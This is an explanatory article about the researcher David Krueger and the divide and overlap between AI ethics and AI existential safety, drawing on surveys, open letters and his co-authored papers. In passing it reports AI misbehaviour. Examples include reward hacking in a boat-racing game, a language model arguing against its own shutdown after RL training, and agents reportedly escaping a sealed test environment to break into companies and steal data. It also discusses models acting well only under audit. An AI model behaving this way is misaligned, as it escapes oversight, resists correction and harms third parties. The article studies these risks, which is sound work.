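# David Krueger on cooperation between AI ethics and AI existential safety

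## What divides AI ethics from AI existential safety, and where does Krueger stand?

David Krueger is a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal and Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit that aims to end the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. He belongs to a community of researchers who fear that AI could cause human extinction. In 2026 he told Henri Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that on the current trajectory the end of humanity is "more likely than not". He has also urged his community to learn from the one that studies the harms AI already does, despite a history of mistrust between the two.

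### The two communities

AI ethics researchers and advocates study present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The field grew out of tests of systems in use. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), gives as examples the uneven error rates of face analysis software across race and gender, and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients. The field is often called FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Its main venue is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which began in 2018.

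AI existential safety, or "x-safety", is work to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Existential risk, or "x-risk", also covers a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what a machine much more intelligent than people might do. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole in the goal its designers set. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that the field's newest work often appears as preprints and blog posts.

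The two fields also differ in funding, though the sources cover this only partly. Roytburg and Miller stress the influence on AI safety of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Ethics researchers see AI safety as a rival with richer funders and better connections. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) record that complaint in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* and cite a Politico report on a "billionaire-backed network" of AI advisers in Washington. They add that some safety researchers deny the imbalance exists.

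Bristow and colleagues describe the stereotypes of both groups in order to challenge them. The stereotypical ethics researcher attributes AI's harms to prejudice and unequal power, thinks the excitement over recent AI is unjustified, and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical safety researcher cares about little besides extinction, treats preventing it as a technical problem of giving a powerful system the right goals, and thinks competition between firms and states leaves individual developers little choice.

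Ethics researchers object that nobody has described how AI would kill everyone, and that people put probabilities on the event without evidence. They see existential safety researchers as a homogeneous group, mostly highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds, who worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them. They also argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Some add that such talk benefits AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful.

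Safety researchers answer that their critics dismiss the danger with insults rather than sound arguments. They think fixing today's algorithms while ignoring an uncontrollable successor would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. They also resent what they see as social and professional punishment for raising the subject in good faith.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of this to a disagreement about probability. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, but ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. Anyone who holds the second view will naturally regard money spent on the problem as wasted, and may doubt the good faith of those who spend it. The two groups also differ in their values. X-safety researchers tend to consider the interests of the greatest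 number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

Even so, dividing the debate into two camps is too simple. Accelerationists want AI to advance faster and reject both groups. Open-source developers, regulators and people outside the rich countries have concerns that fit neither stereotype. Some people on both the political left and right take uncontrollable AI seriously, and others do not. The two communities also agree that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same regulations.

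### The quarrel of 2023

The mistrust between the two fields was several years old when newspapers reported on it. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter's first reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the risks of large language models.

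The four did not welcome the citation. In a reply of 31 March they endorsed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The summary at the top of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, calls the harms of AI "real and present" and blames them on the people and corporations that deploy it. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought the letter served the supporters of the institute that published it. That institute listed the Musk Foundation as its largest donor for 2021, with about $4.2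 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

The two sides were closer on remedies than the tone suggests. The letter's signatories wanted independent audits, liability for harm and new regulators, while the four critics wanted transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. They disagreed largely about how to describe AI and whose priorities should come first.

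Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The statement's preamble explains that it was kept short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text might open up discussion.

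Krueger told both Mattila and a Canadian parliamentary committee that he initiated this statement, although the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) does not identify who had the idea. The release adds that it is crucial to address the harms people already feel, which the statement itself does not mention. This did not satisfy the critics. An essay in Scientific American described wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat of AI, and called its potential to wipe out humanity "imagined".

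Not everyone picked a side. Gebru and other researchers signed a separate statement against AI harms that year. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, shared it and added that a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study thought present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention", VentureBeat reported in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

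### How separate are the two literatures?

Public quarrels tend to exaggerate. Three pairs of authors have since tried to measure the split in the research itself, with rather different methods.

Roytburg and Miller studied which AI safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords, then a language model, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. From these they built a network that links any two authors who wrote a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper. Most of the links (83.1%) joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. They also found that chains of at most five links connected 16.9% of the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

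That gap is real but modest. The same paper describes the connection between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the general structure of co-authorship. Across their papers, 51.0% of the authors in the network matched keywords from both fields.

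People can of course read and argue with each other without writing papers together, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for signs of that. They gathered 3,555 papers: the full proceedings of FAccT and a sister conference on the ethics side, and on the safety side an existing collection plus work from 35 labs and individual researchers, preprints included. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field, and again on how far it joins the concerns of both. The result was lopsided:

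| Type of paper | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Disengaged from the other field | 95.4% |
| Sets both fields side by side without facing the tensions | 72 papers |
| Tries to bridge them | 59 papers |
| Confronts the other field | 32 papers |

Ethics papers were more often confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%), and safety papers more often tried to bridge the two fields (2.14% against 1.19%). These small percentages are uncertain, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's agreement was only fair to moderate when they first checked a sample by hand, and it improved after they had read the model's reasons. The large figure for disengagement also needs careful interpretation. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores don't distinguish a refusal from a paper on a fairness metric whose author had no occasion to mention extinction. They also found the two fields working on many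 of the same problems, such as how to explain a model's output, how to test the model properly, and whose values to build into it.

Silva and Oduro, who are critics of AI safety, used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook ethics papers (1,213). Only 11.3% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 77.8% of ethics papers, which fits the complaint that safety researchers neglect present victims. But only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three quarters dealt with interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacks by testers to find weaknesses) or alignment training (teaching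 a model to behave as its developers intend).

On this evidence, safety researchers who think only about doomsday are rare at the big conferences. The count of 28 papers probably understates the interest in catastrophe, though. Silva and Oduro read only titles and abstracts, gave each paper one main topic, and left out the preprints and blog posts where x-safety researchers put much of their work. They also didn't count motives, so a paper on interpretability is listed under interpretability even if its author hopes to catch a deceptive superintelligence.

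### Krueger's career

Krueger learned about deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, from Hinton's online lectures in 2012, and concluded that superintelligence might be only decades away. He went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field. Krueger later told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that he had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it". He said extinction was a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field. If so, a one-sentence statement signed by famous people was a sensible way to break the taboo.

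Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge from 2021 to 2024. He led a group on deep learning, alignment and safety and was affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*, 2023). In September 2023 the UK government announced that he would work with its Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the UK AI Safety Institute. He was a founding research director there and left in early 2024, after about six months. He told Mattila that the job kept him from speaking to the public, and that technical research and safety testing seemed inadequate to the risk.

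He then moved to Montreal, and in 2025 he founded Evitable (as in "not inevitable"). *David Krueger*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, lists AI ethics, alignment and safety among his research areas. He told Mattila that the source of many of the problems is "more likely to be social than technical", a view that doesn't fit the stereotype of his community.

### What Krueger calls the two sides

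In a 2026 post, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger gives his own history of the vocabulary. He writes that his community adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make worries about extinction respectable by placing them beside ordinary ones, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This worked so well that the term became diluted. Yarin Gal, who shared the post of research director with Krueger at the UK institute, was happy to call his own work "AI safety" but did not consider himself part of existential safety. Others had popularised the term "AI existential safety" to stop this dilution. "Alignment" served for a while as a narrower name for the problem of superintelligent systems that go rogue. By 2026 "AI safety" had again become shorthand for existential safety, and in Krueger's view the Trump administration and technology interests had conflated it with "wokeness"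 to dismiss a wide range of concerns, from unemployment to extinction.

In the same post, he jokes about future historians trying to follow the discourse. In his telling, ethics people mistake safety people for accelerationists and hate them, accelerationists mistake safety people for ethicists and hate them, and the safety people "want to be friends with both of them". This is generous to his own side, since Bristow and colleagues describe safety advocates who belittled ethics researchers' concerns as "pet issues" or as mere arguments about status.

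Krueger also rejects the older names "short-term" and "long-term" safety. People who used them grouped AI ethics with work on crash-proof cars as "short-term", although the two fields were, he writes, "almost entirely separate". His main objection is that the names "baked in the assumption that existential risk was far off", which never seemed right to him and seems less so now that he expects superintelligence within years. Bristow and colleagues had made much the same point in 2024. They added, as Krueger's post does not, that bias and inequality will not end soon and that "short-term" can make the people who work on them sound short-sighted.

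## How does Krueger relate present harms to the risk of extinction?

Krueger's remarks on this subject are brief and spread over six years. In 2020 he thought today's ethics problems might one day matter for human survival. Since then he has placed more emphasis on the social failures he thinks cause AI's dangers in general, and has complained that his own community neglects them.

### Krueger's statements from 2020 to 2026

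Krueger's earliest remark on this is in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long survey of research directions that he wrote with Andrew Critch of UC Berkeley. They thought the AI systems of the time were too limited to threaten human survival but did cause safety problems, such as self-driving cars that endanger people. Some solutions to these problems might carry over to more powerful AI, but those that didn't could create "a false sense of security".

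Critch and Krueger wrote that present systems also raise problems that researchers do not usually class as safety, such as fairness, accountability and transparency. Many of these problems pose no immediate physical danger, but if AI came to have much more impact on the world, they wrote, the ethics of how people govern it "could eventually become matters of existential safety". They compared this with human institutions, which can endanger the public when people run them badly.

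Critch and Krueger summed up these points in a diagram of the relationship between AI safety, ethics and existential safety, in which the AI of 2020 affects the risk of extinction only indirectly, through safety and ethics problems that may become existential later. They do not explain in this passage which fairness problems would become existential, or how. In the preface, they welcomed the overlap as a chance for "fruitful collaborations". They added that they had left out other social issues to keep the report focused, not because they thought them unimportant. They also discussed the possible harmful side effects of each of their 29 research directions. In 2018, a group within the ACM, the computing society that runs FAccT, had urged all computer scientists to do this.

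Safety researchers often divide AI disasters into accidents and misuse. Krueger objected to this in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (30 January 2023). He thought most of the risk was "structural", like climate change, and was "shocked and amazed and dismayed" that even people in the x-safety community did not agree. He argued that calling a disaster an accident excuses people who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people, he wrote, are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

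Like the stereotypical ethics researcher, Krueger holds developers responsible, and like the stereotypical safety researcher, he thinks their incentives push them towards recklessness. These views are hard to combine. One commenter on the post pointed out that people readily blame Boeing for the "accidents" of its 737 MAX aircraft, whereas a "structural" problem sounds like nobody's fault. Krueger conceded the point but still thought "structural" was often the better description, because otherwise people might conclude that developers only need to be more careful.

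In April 2023 Krueger made his case to the public with *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* in New Scientist. The standfirst (the summary under the headline) calls existential risk "more speculative" than present problems like biased AI, but adds that "the basic solution is the same": a robust public discussion. This is the clearest link between the two problems in anything published under Krueger's name, but editors often write standfirsts, so the wording may not be his. The article itself, which ran in print as *Facing AI extinction*, is mostly about other AI researchers. Krueger argued that they had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks after several cycles of hype, and that they were too quick to dismiss outsiders' worries as science fiction.

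In October 2023, Krueger co-authored the consensus paper *Managing AI Risks* with many others, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The paper covers widespread harm to society and deliberate misuse as well as the danger that people permanently lose control of autonomous AI.

His most direct comment on the AI ethics community came on 9 December 2023, in a talk to safety researchers, *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023). He wanted much more technical work that supports governance. He said the FATE and AI ethics community had "a lot of relevant expertise here", but did not specify what it was. As far as he could tell, "nobody in our community actually really understands that community very well", and he told his audience to work on that. He was praising the field for what it could contribute to governance, not saying that discrimination or surveillance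 deserved more of his audience's time.

Krueger continued to criticise his own community, writing in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that it had made "many predictable mistakes by ignoring structural causes of risk", such as trusting companies to put safety above competitiveness. In 2026 he told Mattila that many people in his circles think "almost exclusively about the technical side of things". He also recalled that his early fears about AI included mass automation, mass surveillance and mass manipulation, and at least the last two would be familiar topics at FAccT.

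In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger says that early efforts to make language models safe concentrated on racial and gender bias. He thinks this made it easier for opponents to dismiss all of AI safety as "wokeness", so the overlap between the fields has also hurt AI safety politically.

Also in 2026, after a public event with Senator Bernie Sanders in Washington, Krueger wrote that history had taught him to keep talking. He repeated a foreign colleague's advice to talk even to bitter enemies, and hoped that Sanders would reach people on the left who still think AI is all hype. Some ethics researchers share that view, but Krueger was writing about political opponents and China, and did not mention the AI ethics community.

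### A shared cause

Together, these remarks suggest an argument that Krueger has not published in this form. Companies and governments deploy AI whose harmful effects fall on other people, and those that hold back lose out to competitors. This behavior causes present harms and creates the risk of extinction, so public debate and stronger governance would help with both. The connection may also be more direct, if ordinary harms can build up to a catastrophe.

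Economists call harm to people other than the decision-maker a negative externality. As an example, Krueger suggests in *Facing AI extinction* that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone. A selfish person would weigh the wealth and power against a 1% chance of their own death, but everyone else would face the same risk and might get nothing in return. In a world of about 8 billion people, each such decision would mean 80 million expected deaths.

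The chance of catastrophe grows with the number of developers who take this risk. If 100 developers each independently run a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The calculation is not Krueger's, and the 1% is assumed for illustration.

The combined risk also depends on the assumptions. In his December 2023 talk, Krueger used a different gamble, a billion dollars against a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and said that if such systems exist "we're probably all going to die very quickly". At those odds, 100 independent gambles carry a combined risk of only about 0.01%, and it would take roughly 690,000 to make a catastrophe as likely as not. His conclusion therefore requires a very large number of deployments. Independence is also doubtful, because developers who use similar methods may build systems with the same flaw. In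 the extreme case, 100 gambles with a 1% risk each would all succeed or all fail together, and the total risk would still be 1%.

The gamble still shows why Krueger doesn't expect the market to solve the problem. In the same talk he described a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a system that mostly ignores its instructions, but once the system becomes useful, there is a huge incentive to deploy it, even though it still makes mistakes and nobody knows how it works. So partial progress on alignment can increase the danger.

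Some present harms clearly have the same cause. In one case, engineers disabled a self-driving car's emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious beside competitors' vehicles. When a forum post described the case as an accident, Krueger objected, because he saw it as a decision to put appearance above safety.

Brauner and Chan, who helped to organise the 2023 extinction statement, made the fullest case that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay for TIME, they argued that developers do not know how to build systems that reliably behave as intended, and that competition and weak accountability encourage them to deploy AI without enough checks. One of their examples is a health-care algorithm that discriminated against Black patients because it used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need, when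 hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients. Alignment researchers worry about a similar problem, in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in for the real goal.

However, competition does not explain why hospitals spent less on Black patients, which Brauner and Chan themselves attribute to institutionalised racism. Nor does it explain their example of the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud based on risk profiles created with AI. The authority has no competitors and adopted the system for efficiency. Human extinction would also kill the developers who caused it, whereas an official who deploys an unfair fraud detector doesn't expect to become its victim. Fear for their own lives might therefore persuade powerful people to prevent extinction, but it won't do much to help families wrongly accused of fraud.

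### A shared remedy

If the cause is partly social, better algorithms alone won't remove it. Krueger wrote in a profile for the Future of Life Institute that technical research is "unlikely" to play a decisive role against existential risk. In a 2023 interview with the University of Cambridge, he described problems ranging from climate change to nuclear war as failures to make good collective decisions, and called for more public awareness and international cooperation.

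Brauner and Chan proposed democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI companies, meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social impacts. They noted that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could one day detect a system that tries to escape human control.

Krueger has doubts about two of these four remedies for the most powerful systems. He told Mattila that safety testing "provides false assurances", which is a problem for any audit that relies on it. He also said that enforcing a human role in AI decisions would need "unprecedented levels of surveillance", because anyone can run software on their own computer. He would prefer to get rid of the advanced chips, the giant data centres and the means of making more. In September 2026 he called for "an immediate, indefinite international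 moratorium on frontier AI development", according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*.

A moratorium of that kind would do little about existing harms. The Dutch fraud detector did not need frontier AI, and a ban on new models would leave similar systems running. So the claim that "the basic solution is the same" described Krueger's position better in 2023 than it does now, at least if the solution means particular policies. The claim still holds if the solution means democratic control of AI, because a public with the power to stop a superintelligence project could also stop a discriminatory welfare system. That is a good reason for the two communities to support democratic control, but they would still have to decide how to use it.

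### From ordinary harms to catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects present harms to existential risk more directly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system kills everyone in pursuit of its goal. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor.

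Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals attack power grids through household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem is serious on its own, and together they leave society unable to withstand a shock.

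On this account, work on present harms can itself be work on existential safety. Kasirzadeh contrasts this view with the usual separation of the two kinds of work, and cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". But she concedes in a footnote that not all social or ethical risks have existential implications. Discrimination, perhaps the central topic of AI ethics, is on her general list of social risks but isn't one of the main headings of her 2040 scenario.

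Krueger helped to develop a different gradual account in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), on which he was fifth of six authors. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, accepted a version as a position paper that year. *Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human wishes fairly well. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and also, less obviously, because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for each other.

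AI could change this without a rebellion. A company that kept close human oversight would lose business to one that let AI decide. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion in favour of more automation. GDP might rise throughout, which would hide the loss of control. Eventually people might be unable to obtain land, energy and other necessities. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could plausibly end in extinction.

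In Kasirzadeh's account, accumulated damage ends in collapse, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their influence in a society that seems to be thriving. Present harms therefore play a smaller part in its argument. They matter mainly where they show that a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, since AI could pursue those outcomes more effectively. An ethics researcher might also object to the paper's starting point, because an economy that serves human wishes "fairly well" on average may serve some groups very badly. Kulveit and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether existing systems are just.

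In a 2026 post, *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, Krueger came closer to the concerns of AI ethics. He wrote that one could argue disempowerment is already under way through advertising, corporate media and money in politics, and that it can happen "even with stupid AI". He saw a significant resemblance to left-wing criticism of capitalism, but didn't fully endorse that criticism, because he was often unsure what its proponents meant by capitalism and because governments, including communist ones, have also turned on their own people. The post goes further than the 2020 report with Critch, in which present systems posed no existential risk, but the claim is tentative, and Krueger admits it is unclear how far back to trace the process.

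The same post has another version of the gamble, a button that pays $1,000,000 each time someone presses it. In one variant, each press warms the Earth by a fraction of a degree. In the other, each press has a 1% chance of destroying the world. Krueger uses both variants to make the same point about externalities, whether the damage is gradual or sudden. He also doubts that gradual and sudden catastrophes will stay separate. He thinks one of the most likely outcomes is that competition causes people to hand over power and race recklessly towards superintelligence at the same time, until an AI system goes rogue.

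The weakest part of both gradual accounts is the assumption that people will let the catastrophe happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back, even though societies reflect on what is happening to them and threatened groups organise. The objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "Not necessarily", because AI could weaken the institutions through which people resist. But they argue only that resistance may fail, without indicating how likely that is. Krueger founded an organisation whose name means that the outcome is avoidable, so he can hardly reject Jedlička's point altogether.

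### Shared causes and separate priorities

None of this has changed how Krueger himself ranks the risks. He told Mattila that the end of humanity is probably the outcome he thinks about most. He also described a future in which only the owners of AI companies have any power and nobody else can find a job. Many ethics researchers would consider that a disaster in itself, but Krueger thought it would probably be temporary and did not count it among the worst cases, which for him are extinction and the disempowerment of humanity as a whole.

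People who agreed completely about causes could still disagree about priorities. Brauner and Chan compare AI to the climate crisis, in which governments must deal with air pollution and present disasters as well as prevent worse ones later. The comparison is apt, but it also illustrates this disagreement. Coal plants produce both soot and carbon dioxide, and closing them reduces both. A filter removes only the soot, so people who agree about coal may still disagree about whether to spend money on filters. Brauner and Chan accept that work on present harms and work on extinction sometimes differ.

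Critics can also use the shared remedy to argue against Krueger's campaign. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that researchers can reduce existential risk by addressing "tangible and pressing challenges", without making extinction a global priority. If ordinary regulation protects against both dangers, a campaign about extinction may be unnecessary. Krueger has to answer that ordinary regulation is not enough, as his call for a moratorium implies. But the more he relies on that answer, the less the two communities' remedies have in common.

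## What has Krueger done with people outside his own community?

In 2023 and 2024 Krueger co-authored several papers on subjects that matter to both communities, including three for the ethics conference FAccT. By 2026 he was working full-time on Evitable and had turned to public campaigning, where his partners were climate groups, a nurses' union and student organisations rather than ethics researchers.

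### A FAccT paper on agentic systems

The most ambitious of the papers is *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023). It came out in February, a month before the open letter that set off that year's quarrel, and was presented at FAccT in Chicago in June. It is about systems that pursue goals through their own actions with little human direction, few of which were in public use at the time.

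Krueger was one of the paper's 22 authors. He, Alan Chan of Mila and Tegan Maharaj of the University of Toronto did the most to set its direction and framing, though of the three, only Chan and Maharaj are listed among the main writers in the note on contributions. Fourteen of the authors, including John Burden of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, were at Cambridge, where Krueger then taught. The paper lists institutions but not fields, so it is unclear from the author list how many came from AI ethics. Some of the funding came from the existential safety side, as Chan had support from Open Philanthropy and the Effective Ventures Foundation, both closely tied to effective altruism.

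Chan and colleagues, however, begin their argument on the ethics side, with harms that FATE researchers had already documented, such as toxic language and the reinforcement of unjust power, and with that field's own call to anticipate harms instead of only reacting to them. They cite "Stochastic Parrots" among the warnings against exaggerating what models can do. They add that it is also important not to understate what models may soon be able to do. Safety researchers' usual complaint about ethics researchers is that they understate this.

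They do not say where agency begins. They list four characteristics, and the more of these a system has, especially in combination, the more agentic they consider it. A hiring tool can illustrate all four, although the example is not theirs:

| Characteristic | Meaning | Tool that ranks CVs | Autonomous recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it | Scores CVs on criteria the employer chose | Receives the order "fill this post" and works out the steps |
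| Directness of impact | Its actions affect the world with no human in between | A manager reads the ranking and decides | Contacts, interviews and rejects people itself |
| Goal-directedness | It acts as if designed to achieve a measurable objective | Produces a score and stops | Changes its adverts and questions to get more hires who stay two years |
| Long-term planning | Its decisions depend on one another over time | Judges each CV separately | Courts candidates for months before a post is free |

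A machine can run for a long time without an operator and still have little agency in this sense. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, which are highly autonomous but affect only the product they are making.

Suppose that mothers of young children left the company sooner than other employees. A recruiting tool with the two-year objective might learn to place adverts where few mothers would see them. Nobody told it to discriminate, and an auditor who checked the rejected applications would find nothing wrong, because the mothers never applied. An ethics researcher would call this indirect discrimination, while a safety researcher would call it reward hacking, because the objective left a loophole. Both would be right, and the problem gets harder as the tool becomes more agentic.

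Chan and colleagues sort the harms they expect into three groups. One group is systemic, delayed harms, which build up from decisions that look trivial one at a time. Their example is a single rent-setting algorithm that may have raised housing costs across the United States. They also note that recommendation systems trained to maximise long-term engagement have an incentive to change what users want, and that YouTube and Facebook were already using such systems.

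They call the second group collective disempowerment. FATE researchers had long studied how automated decisions take power away from individuals, for instance in courts and public services. Chan and colleagues extend this to whole societies. Power could become concentrated in a "coding elite" of developers, executives, investors and computer science professors, a class that includes Krueger. People could also lose power altogether, as separate groups each find it worthwhile to delegate more to machines. Each group might find its own share of the risk too small to worry about. People would then struggle to understand the long-term plans behind the decisions that govern them, so they could not meaningfully consent. *Gradual Disempowerment* made much of the same argument two years later, but this paper framed it in terms of power and accountability.

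The third group, harms yet to be identified, is closest to the traditional worries of AI safety. In one example, an AI playing a boat-racing video game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. Another example comes from an experiment with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for reaching goals. More of this training made a language model more likely to express a wish for wealth or to argue against its own shutdown. Chan and colleagues warn against overstating this result, because expressing a desire is different from acting on it.

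The abstract and conclusion don't use the word "extinction". This makes the paper easier for an ethics researcher to accept, but it also makes the agreement less significant, because someone could accept everything the paper says about recruiters and rents and still think the chance of AI killing everyone is negligible.

Two of the objections Chan and colleagues discuss come from AI ethics. One is that calling software an agent excuses its makers from responsibility. They reply that it does not, just as an employer can be liable for negligently hiring someone who causes harm. This is a good legal answer, but it may not be enough in practice, since companies do blame "the algorithm". The other objection is that work on the harms of future systems can make those systems seem inevitable, a form of techno-determinism. Chan and colleagues answer that a person can campaign to ban a technology while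 studying how to limit its damage, and Krueger himself later took up such campaigning.

Some of their remedies are also borrowed. They recommend audits and two kinds of documentation for AI systems: datasheets, which Timnit Gebru helped devise, and model cards, which Margaret Mitchell helped devise. Weeks later, both women publicly attacked the pause letter. Chan and colleagues also suggest that the law bar systems above a certain threshold of agency from sectors such as health care, finance and criminal justice.

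They claimed only that developers would overcome or ignore the existing limits under pressure to deploy, not that far more agentic systems would arrive soon. That forecast has held up well. By June 2026 *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which cites the 2023 paper, was examining how software developers supervise the agents that work for them. According to an essay in the progressive outlet Common Dreams, OpenAI's agents escaped the same year from a test environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, broke into several companies and stole data from one of them, Hugging Face. The agents were pursuing their assigned objective by methods nobody had specified.

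### Manipulation, audits and visibility

Krueger also co-authored a narrower paper, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), about when a system manipulates people even though its designers never intended it to. Ethics researchers encounter this problem in social media feeds, and safety researchers fear that a powerful system could talk its overseers out of switching it off.

The paper describes manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, harm and covertness. A system may have an incentive to change people, as when a video site earns more from viewers whose tastes are easy to predict. It has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, whether or not it is conscious. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and it distinguishes manipulation from open persuasion.

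In August 2023, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* applied these definitions to the European Union's AI law, while pointing out how hard it is to establish that a machine engages in "a reasoning or planning process". In October 2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* still relied on much the same distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can evaluate, and manipulation, which often works covertly.

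Audits have been central to AI ethics since its early tests of face analysis software. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a FAccT paper, Krueger and his co-authors argued that auditors need more access than they usually get. Black-box access only lets an auditor give the system inputs and study its outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings. Outputs may be enough to show that a system makes more errors with one group of people than another, but they are less useful for ruling out a flaw that appears only in rare conditions, or the possibility that a model behaves well because it is being tested.

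Later that year *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit, because it lets an auditor query a system repeatedly and see how it would really behave. The paper left open when auditors need more. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum may not be enough. By 2026 the demand for outside scrutiny had spread well beyond conferences, and the Common Dreams essay called for laws requiring independent inspection and safety evaluations. Krueger had grown more sceptical by then, and his answer to weak audits was a moratorium rather than the better access proposed in 2024.

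*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), another FAccT paper with Krueger among its authors, assessed three ways to keep track of what agents do:

- Agent identifiers show that an agent is taking part in an interaction, and which one. An attached card can give more information for investigators.
- Real-time monitoring flags problematic behaviour as it happens.
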